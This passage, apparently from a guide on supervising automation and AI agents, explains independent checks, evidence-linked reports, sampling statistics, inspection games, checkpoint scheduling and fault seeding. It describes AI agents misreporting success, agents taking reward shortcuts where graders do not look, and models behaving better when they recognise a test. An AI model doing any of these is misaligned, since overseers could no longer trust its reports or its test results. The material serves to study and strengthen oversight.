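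Even a tamper-proof log records only what the agent did and what its commands printed. If an agent wrote a script that printed "225 tests passed" without running any tests, the log would still contain that line. Many software teams address this by having a separate server run the tests on a fresh copy of the code. The result then reaches the operator independently of the agent, but if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. A person, or at least a different model working from the original request, should write the most important tests.

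### Linking each claim to its evidence

A log with hundreds of entries is hard to use unless each claim in the report is linked to the relevant ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 63% of the claims in agents' reports were about actions, such as editing a file, and 32% were about outcomes, such as having fixed a bug. A log can confirm an action directly, but confirming an outcome requires a record of the action that verified it, because an edit may not have had the intended effect. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

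| Claim | Record of the action | Record that would support the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The login error no longer occurs | An edit to the login code | A test that failed before the edit and passed after it |
| The new version is running | A command to install it | A health check that names the new version |
| The plugin starts normally | A completed build | A successful start in the real application |

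The test in the first row has to have failed before the edit. A test that passes with or without the edit has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its passing is no evidence that the edit worked.

Yang and colleagues found real cases like those in the last two rows. One agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. Another tested a plugin with a simulated version of the program it was meant to work with, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. Both agents had run genuine checks, so a user who only confirmed that a check existed would have missed the errors.

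Yang and colleagues recommend that a report identify the version it covers, the conditions of each check, the supporting record, and anything still unverified. The plugin report would then have stated that the plugin started with a simulated program and that nobody had tried it with the real one. The work done would still get credit, and the user could see what to try next.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could mark every outcome claim that has no verifying action in the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that draws an agent's session as a graph. The system groups the raw records into pieces of evidence and stages of work, and connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. Demonstrations on data analysis and coding show that these links are feasible, but not whether reviewers who have them catch more errors. The Magentic-UI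 study gives some reason for caution, since its linked interface increased people's confidence in wrong answers.

Drawing each link requires a judgment, and the agent under review should not make it for its own report. The standard of proof should also be reasonable. FaithDetector, the program that Yang and colleagues built to check reports, rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because no later step confirmed it. Human reviewers had accepted the claim because the file had been absent beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and such installations normally create it.

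### What to do when channels disagree

A disagreement between channels shows the operator that something is wrong, but often not what. If one of the pumping station's two independent monitors reports a fault and the other reports "normal", the chance of a fault is about 3%, because the reports almost cancel out. Two working monitors would disagree in about 6% of shifts, and each would be the one reporting the fault about half the time. If the same monitor reports "normal" in six disagreements in a row, the odds that it is dead rise by a factor of about 64. With the single monitor described earlier, it took more than 80 quiet shifts to get evidence that strong.

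Stengel explains that two channels can reveal a failure but can't identify which one has failed. With three, a system can use the middle value, so a single bad channel never has control. But the device that compares them can itself fail, and two channels with a shared fault will outvote a sound one. Adding channels also adds faults. If each channel has a 1% chance of having failed, the chance that at least one of three has failed is almost 3%. Operators who see many harmless disagreements may start to ignore them.

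If the process has a safe state, the operator should usually put it in that state before working out which channel is right. Knight and Leveson give two examples of systems that do this automatically. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the outputs of two programs disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps, and the crew could land safely without it.

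When stopping is dangerous or very expensive, as it is for an aircraft in flight, operators need a third source of information, preferably one that works on a different principle. Until they have one, they should treat both readings as doubtful and choose an action that would be tolerable if either were true. They should not average the readings, because the midpoint between a right value and a wrong one is also wrong. They should also be wary of choosing the reading they expected, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did when the buoys and lights did not match their map.

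When an automated system and an independent check disagree, the system's explanation shouldn't settle the matter, since its reliability is what the operator is trying to establish. For example, a coding agent may report that all the tests passed while a separate server reports a failure. If the agent attributes the failure to a file missing from the server, it may be right, but a developer can check for the file before accepting the code.

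### What remote operation removes

An operator on site can check the system through several independent channels that nobody designed. The boiler operator Zuboff interviewed could listen to the boiler, and a ship's officer can look out the window. Moving the operator off site removes these channels, and often nobody had listed them as safety equipment.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes operators who supervise crewless ships from a control centre on land and take over when the automation can't resolve a situation. Each ship carries cameras, laser scanners, weather instruments and microphones, and software combines their data into a picture for the operator. These sensors can detect things a person on the bridge would miss, especially at night.

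But everything the sensors detect passes through the ship's software and its data link. In terms of the earlier formula, even if the sensors rarely fail together, the link gives the display as a whole a large share of common-cause failures. If the link freezes, a plausible but outdated picture could also stay on the screen. Showing the age of each reading would help, as long as the software on land calculates that age itself instead of relying on the ship to report it.

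Designers can restore some of the operator's ability to check the software independently. A few raw camera images, signed by the camera and sent over a separate radio, would let the operator compare the scene with the software's picture. Zhang and colleagues describe a European project, AUTOSHIP, that proposes adding sensors on shore to reduce costs. These sensors could also provide an independent check, since a shore radar can measure a ship's position without using data from the ship. The ship's automatic identification signal is not an independent check, even though it appears on other people's screens, because it normally repeats the position from the ship's own satellite receiver.

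## Deciding what to check and how often

Independent checks take time, so an operator who made every possible check would save little by using the machine. For a single report, the operator can weigh the time a check would take against the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if

chance the report is false × loss if it is false × chance the check finds the error > cost of the check

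In this hypothetical example, 5% of a coding agent's reports are false, whatever their subject. The agent first reports that it has corrected the wording on a web page. It then reports that it has backed up a customer database, and the user is about to delete the original. The table gives invented figures for the minutes of work involved.

| | Corrected wording | Database backup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the report is false | 5% | 5% |
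| Loss if it is false | 20 | 6,000 |
| Chance a check finds the error | 90% | 90% |
| Average loss a check prevents | 0.9 | 270 |
| Cost of the check | 3 | 30 |

The user should accept the report about the wording and test the backup. Testing the backup is worthwhile if the chance of a false report is above about 0.6%, but checking the wording is worthwhile only if that chance is above 17%. The user trusts the agent equally in both cases, so checking one and not the other doesn't necessarily mean that trust is badly calibrated.

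The rule counts only losses that the check can still prevent. Testing the backup after deleting the original would be too late. A check that uses the same source as the report is unlikely to find an error, so it may not be worth making even when the stakes are high.

Sometimes more checks pass this test than anyone has time for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code. A reviewer short of time should start with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute. Designers can also make checks quicker or easier. The same work cites a study in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If a side-by-side view cut the wording check to 30 seconds, that check would be worth making too.

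### What a random sample can show

To apply the rule, the operator must estimate how often reports are false, which they can do by checking some at random. These checks can be worthwhile even on routine work, because they provide evidence about the unchecked reports.

Suppose 5 of 100 reports are false and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The chance that all five false reports are among the 80 unchecked ones is

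80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

so the reviewer has a 68% chance of finding at least one.

| Reports checked | Chance of finding at least one false report | False reports left unchecked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 68% | 4.0 |
| 45 | 95% | 2.75 |

Checking a sample of reports can reveal a problem but still leave most of the errors uncorrected. If a single false report could do serious harm, the reviewer needs to check every report of that kind.

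The error rate can be surprisingly high even when a sample contains no errors. If a share *p* of reports is false, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 30 clean checks, the limit is about 10%, though a machine with a 10% error rate would still produce no errors in 30 checks about 4% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean checks, and reaching the backup's break-even point takes about 540.

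These formulas depend on several assumptions:

- The reviewer chooses reports at random, without avoiding those that are hard to check.
- Each check finds any error present. If checks find only 80% of errors, the limit after 30 clean checks rises from 10% to 12.5%.
- Errors occur independently. If one misunderstanding can spoil a whole day's reports, 30 reports from the same day may be worth little more than one.
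- The error rate stays the same.

The upper limit is also a poor input to the cost rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. After 30 clean checks, an operator who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would estimate a 3.1% chance that the next report is false. Another common neutral starting point gives 1.6%. If similar machines had averaged one false report in 100, and the operator gave that record the weight of 100 checks, the estimate would be 0.8%. If a check breaks even at 2%, only the first of these estimates justifies making it, so the starting point should be chosen as carefully as the sample.

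The more accurate a machine is, the more checks it takes to verify its accuracy. Under the 3/*n* formula, showing that the error rate is below a tenth of the previous limit takes ten times as many clean checks. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds a steeper increase for verifying that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the acceptable gap between the two shrinks in proportion to the error rate, the number of cases required grows at least with the inverse square of that rate, or roughly a hundredfold when the error rate falls tenfold.

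### When the machine or its task changes

Suppose an agent has passed 300 random checks when its developer releases a new version, which then passes ten. If the old checks provide no evidence about the new version, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%. (The 26% comes from the exact formula, which gives a lower figure than 3/*n* with so few checks.) If the user counts each old check as a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 40 checks and the limit is about 7.5%. The size of the discount is a matter of judgment, but applying no discount means assuming that the update changed nothing.

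Past checks can be less informative when the task changes, as Claude Fable 5's uneven record on coding summaries and file reviews suggests. Users should therefore keep separate counts for different kinds of work. Thirty checks that found no errors are weak evidence about database backups if 29 of them were on web-page wording.

### Checks that the other side can predict

Unlike a jammed gauge, a supplier or an attacker can adapt to an inspection schedule. If a supplier files one report each weekday and the inspector always checks Monday's, a supplier who knows the schedule can safely falsify the other four. Checking a random fifth of the reports takes the same number of checks but gives every false report a 20% chance of being checked.

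Game theorists study such conflicts as inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine for travelling without a ticket is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. The table shows what the transport company and the passenger gain or lose.

| | Passenger pays the fare | Passenger doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
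| Company checks | Company +€1.50, passenger −€3 | Company +€58.50, passenger −€60 |
| Company doesn't check | Company +€3, passenger −€3 | Company €0, passenger €0 |

If the company always checked, every passenger would pay and the checks would be a waste. If it never checked, nobody would pay. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that both sides act at random with certain probabilities:

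- The company checks with probability fare ÷ fine = 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A passenger then loses €3 on average with or without a ticket.
- Passengers travel without paying with probability cost of a check ÷ fine = 1.50 ÷ 60, or 2.5%. The average fine from a check then just covers its cost.

A cheaper check would reduce cheating in this equilibrium but leave the checking rate at 5%. A higher fine would reduce both.

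According to the model, fines should cover the cost of inspection, but in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, so the inspections weren't purely random. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled. Avenhaus notes that when some violations are more profitable than others, inspectors should concentrate on the more profitable ones, although violators will concentrate on them too.

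An inspector can gain by announcing the rate of checks while keeping the targets secret, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. If the company credibly promised to check slightly more than 5% of passengers, every passenger who cared only about money would buy a ticket. The company's income would hardly change, but the cheating would stop, which matters more when a violation can damage a plant. The promise may not need to be binding. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-term offenders does as well as one who can commit to a rate.

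Penalties in training can affect an AI agent in much the same way as fines. If a shortcut earns one point of reward and a grader who finds it deducts 20 points, random checks on more than 5% of attempts make the shortcut unprofitable on average. But if graders always inspect the same files, training can favour careful work on those files and shortcuts elsewhere. Changing the checking rate after training ends won't have the same effect, though the model may still behave differently when its surroundings look like a test.

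### Machines that recognise a test

Current language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model tested from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

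This experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question while working or act on the answer. Other evidence suggests that recognising a test can matter. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

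If a machine behaves better when it recognises a check, clean checks are weak evidence about its unchecked work. Suppose an agent writes false reports 10% of the time, but never when it recognises a check, and it recognises 80% of checks. Its error rate during checks is only 2%, so it has a 55% chance of passing 30 of them, compared with 4% if it couldn't recognise any. Only about six of the 30 checks show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a check, and six clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 39% at 95% confidence. If it recognised every check, no number of clean results would be evidence about the rest of its work.

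A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has detected that its actions in the test have no real consequences.

Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by auditing real work after the agent has finished it. If they choose reports at random after submission, nothing in the task can reveal which ones they will check. They need to keep the logs and files for every report, since they could choose any of them. They still need to check irreversible actions beforehand.

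### How often to look at a process

A supervisor of a continuous process has to choose when to look as well as what to look at. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes two approaches. One comes from the sampling theorem in communication theory. To follow a signal that fluctuates at up to *W* cycles per second, an observer must sample it 2*W* times per second. If the fastest cycle in a pump's pressure takes ten minutes, the operator should check it every five minutes.

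John Senders and colleagues tested this with four meters that fluctuated at different speeds. Beginners scanned the meters in various ways, such as clockwise around the display. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem requires.

The theorem treats every instrument as equally important. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, instead chose the interval with the best payoff. Moray explains that an observation becomes less useful as the process drifts from its last known state, but each new observation carries a penalty. The best time to look again balances this loss of usefulness against the penalty.

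A simpler calculation applies the same idea to hidden faults. Suppose a fault that the pumping station's controller can't detect starts once every 400 hours on average, costs $200 an hour until someone finds it, and always shows up in a $25 inspection. With an inspection every *T* hours, a fault lasts *T*/2 hours on average before someone finds it, so the average cost per hour is about

25 ÷ *T* + (1 ÷ 400) × 200 × *T* ÷ 2

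This cost is lowest, at $5, when *T* is 10 hours. Inspecting every 5 or every 20 hours costs $6.25. The best interval grows with the square root of the time between faults, so a pump that fails a quarter as often needs inspections half as often. Moderate errors in the interval add little cost, so an operator can use this method with rough estimates.

#### Checkpoints in an agent's task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, adapted this kind of reasoning to AI agents. They assume that a user who finds a mistake goes back to the last approved step, looks for the first wrong step after it, corrects that step and has the agent redo the work from there. They use this model to choose the checkpoints that minimise expected total time.

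For example, suppose an agent takes 20 seconds for each of eight steps and makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent must redo only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is in step 8 instead, the earlier check makes it quicker to find but doesn't reduce the work the agent must redo.

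In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, the model's checkpoints cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. About 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. But every run in the time comparison contained a mistake. At the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checkpoints would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller.

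### Planting known faults

When faults are rare, operators get little practice at finding them, and managers can't tell whether few reported faults mean good equipment or poor checking. Seeding, or inserting known faults, helps with both problems. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons or other banned items to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the added item, and the system records their performance.

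A manager can also use seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the manager plants 20 errors in an agent's reports, and a reviewer finds 16 of them along with 8 real ones. If the reviewer finds 80% of real errors too, there were about 10, and about two remain. But finding 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the total number of real errors could be from about 8 to 14. Allowing for luck in finding the real errors would widen that range further.

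The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results before judging a screener, and using a large library of images that represent the items screeners need to find.

A planted fault tests only the parts of the system between the point where it is inserted and the operator, including the operator. A false "fault" message on the pumping station's screen tests only the operator. If a technician safely lowers the pressure at the gauge, the test also covers the gauge, the controller and the data link. A projected image of a weapon tests the screener but not the X-ray machine, whereas a dummy weapon in a bag tests both. Testers have to remove planted faults afterwards, and operators must treat every alarm as real until someone confirms otherwise.

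Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missing alarms during training later monitored the alarm function better and overlooked fewer faults than those who had only heard that failures might occur. They were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses or rejecting wrong ones. A seeding programme therefore needs false diagnoses and false reports of success as well as missing alarms.

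### Assigning checks by procedure

People may not follow even a well-designed schedule. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, found that people tended to avoid long intervals between observations even when these were best. Moray was more worried that operators would check too seldom for rare events, because a check that never finds anything goes unrewarded and they may gradually stop making it. Zhou and colleagues found that people wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at them.

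Experience may bring people closer to the best schedule for checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants did, but they improved over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper. They may have needed time to learn how often to look.

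These findings favour having a procedure assign the checks rather than leaving them to the operator's judgement. Moray proposed that a computer record which displays an operator opens and prompt the operator to look at neglected ones, but warned that operators might come to rely entirely on the prompts. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some direct support for assigned checks, since its checkpoints came from a model and most participants welcomed them. But its sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and mistakes were common, so it doesn't show whether people would keep checking carefully for months while finding almost no mistakes.

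Software can also adjust the schedule as results arrive. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, 2026) presents algorithms that use a confidence score to decide which of an AI system's decisions to send to an expert. They aim to minimise audits while keeping the rate of unaudited errors below a limit that the user sets. This guarantee holds even if the score is inaccurate, but an audit removes an error only if the expert recognises it. In tests on harmful requests, text annotation and data labelling, the algorithms needed substantially fewer audits than the methods Gibbs compared them with.

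Requiring a check doesn't ensure that it is a good one. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, plotted the ship's position every hour, but they copied it from the GPS. A better procedure would have required them to write down the reading from a specified separate source, such as the Loran-C receiver, before looking at the GPS. It would also have stated how large a difference between the two called for action, and given the officer on watch the authority to slow or stop the ship.
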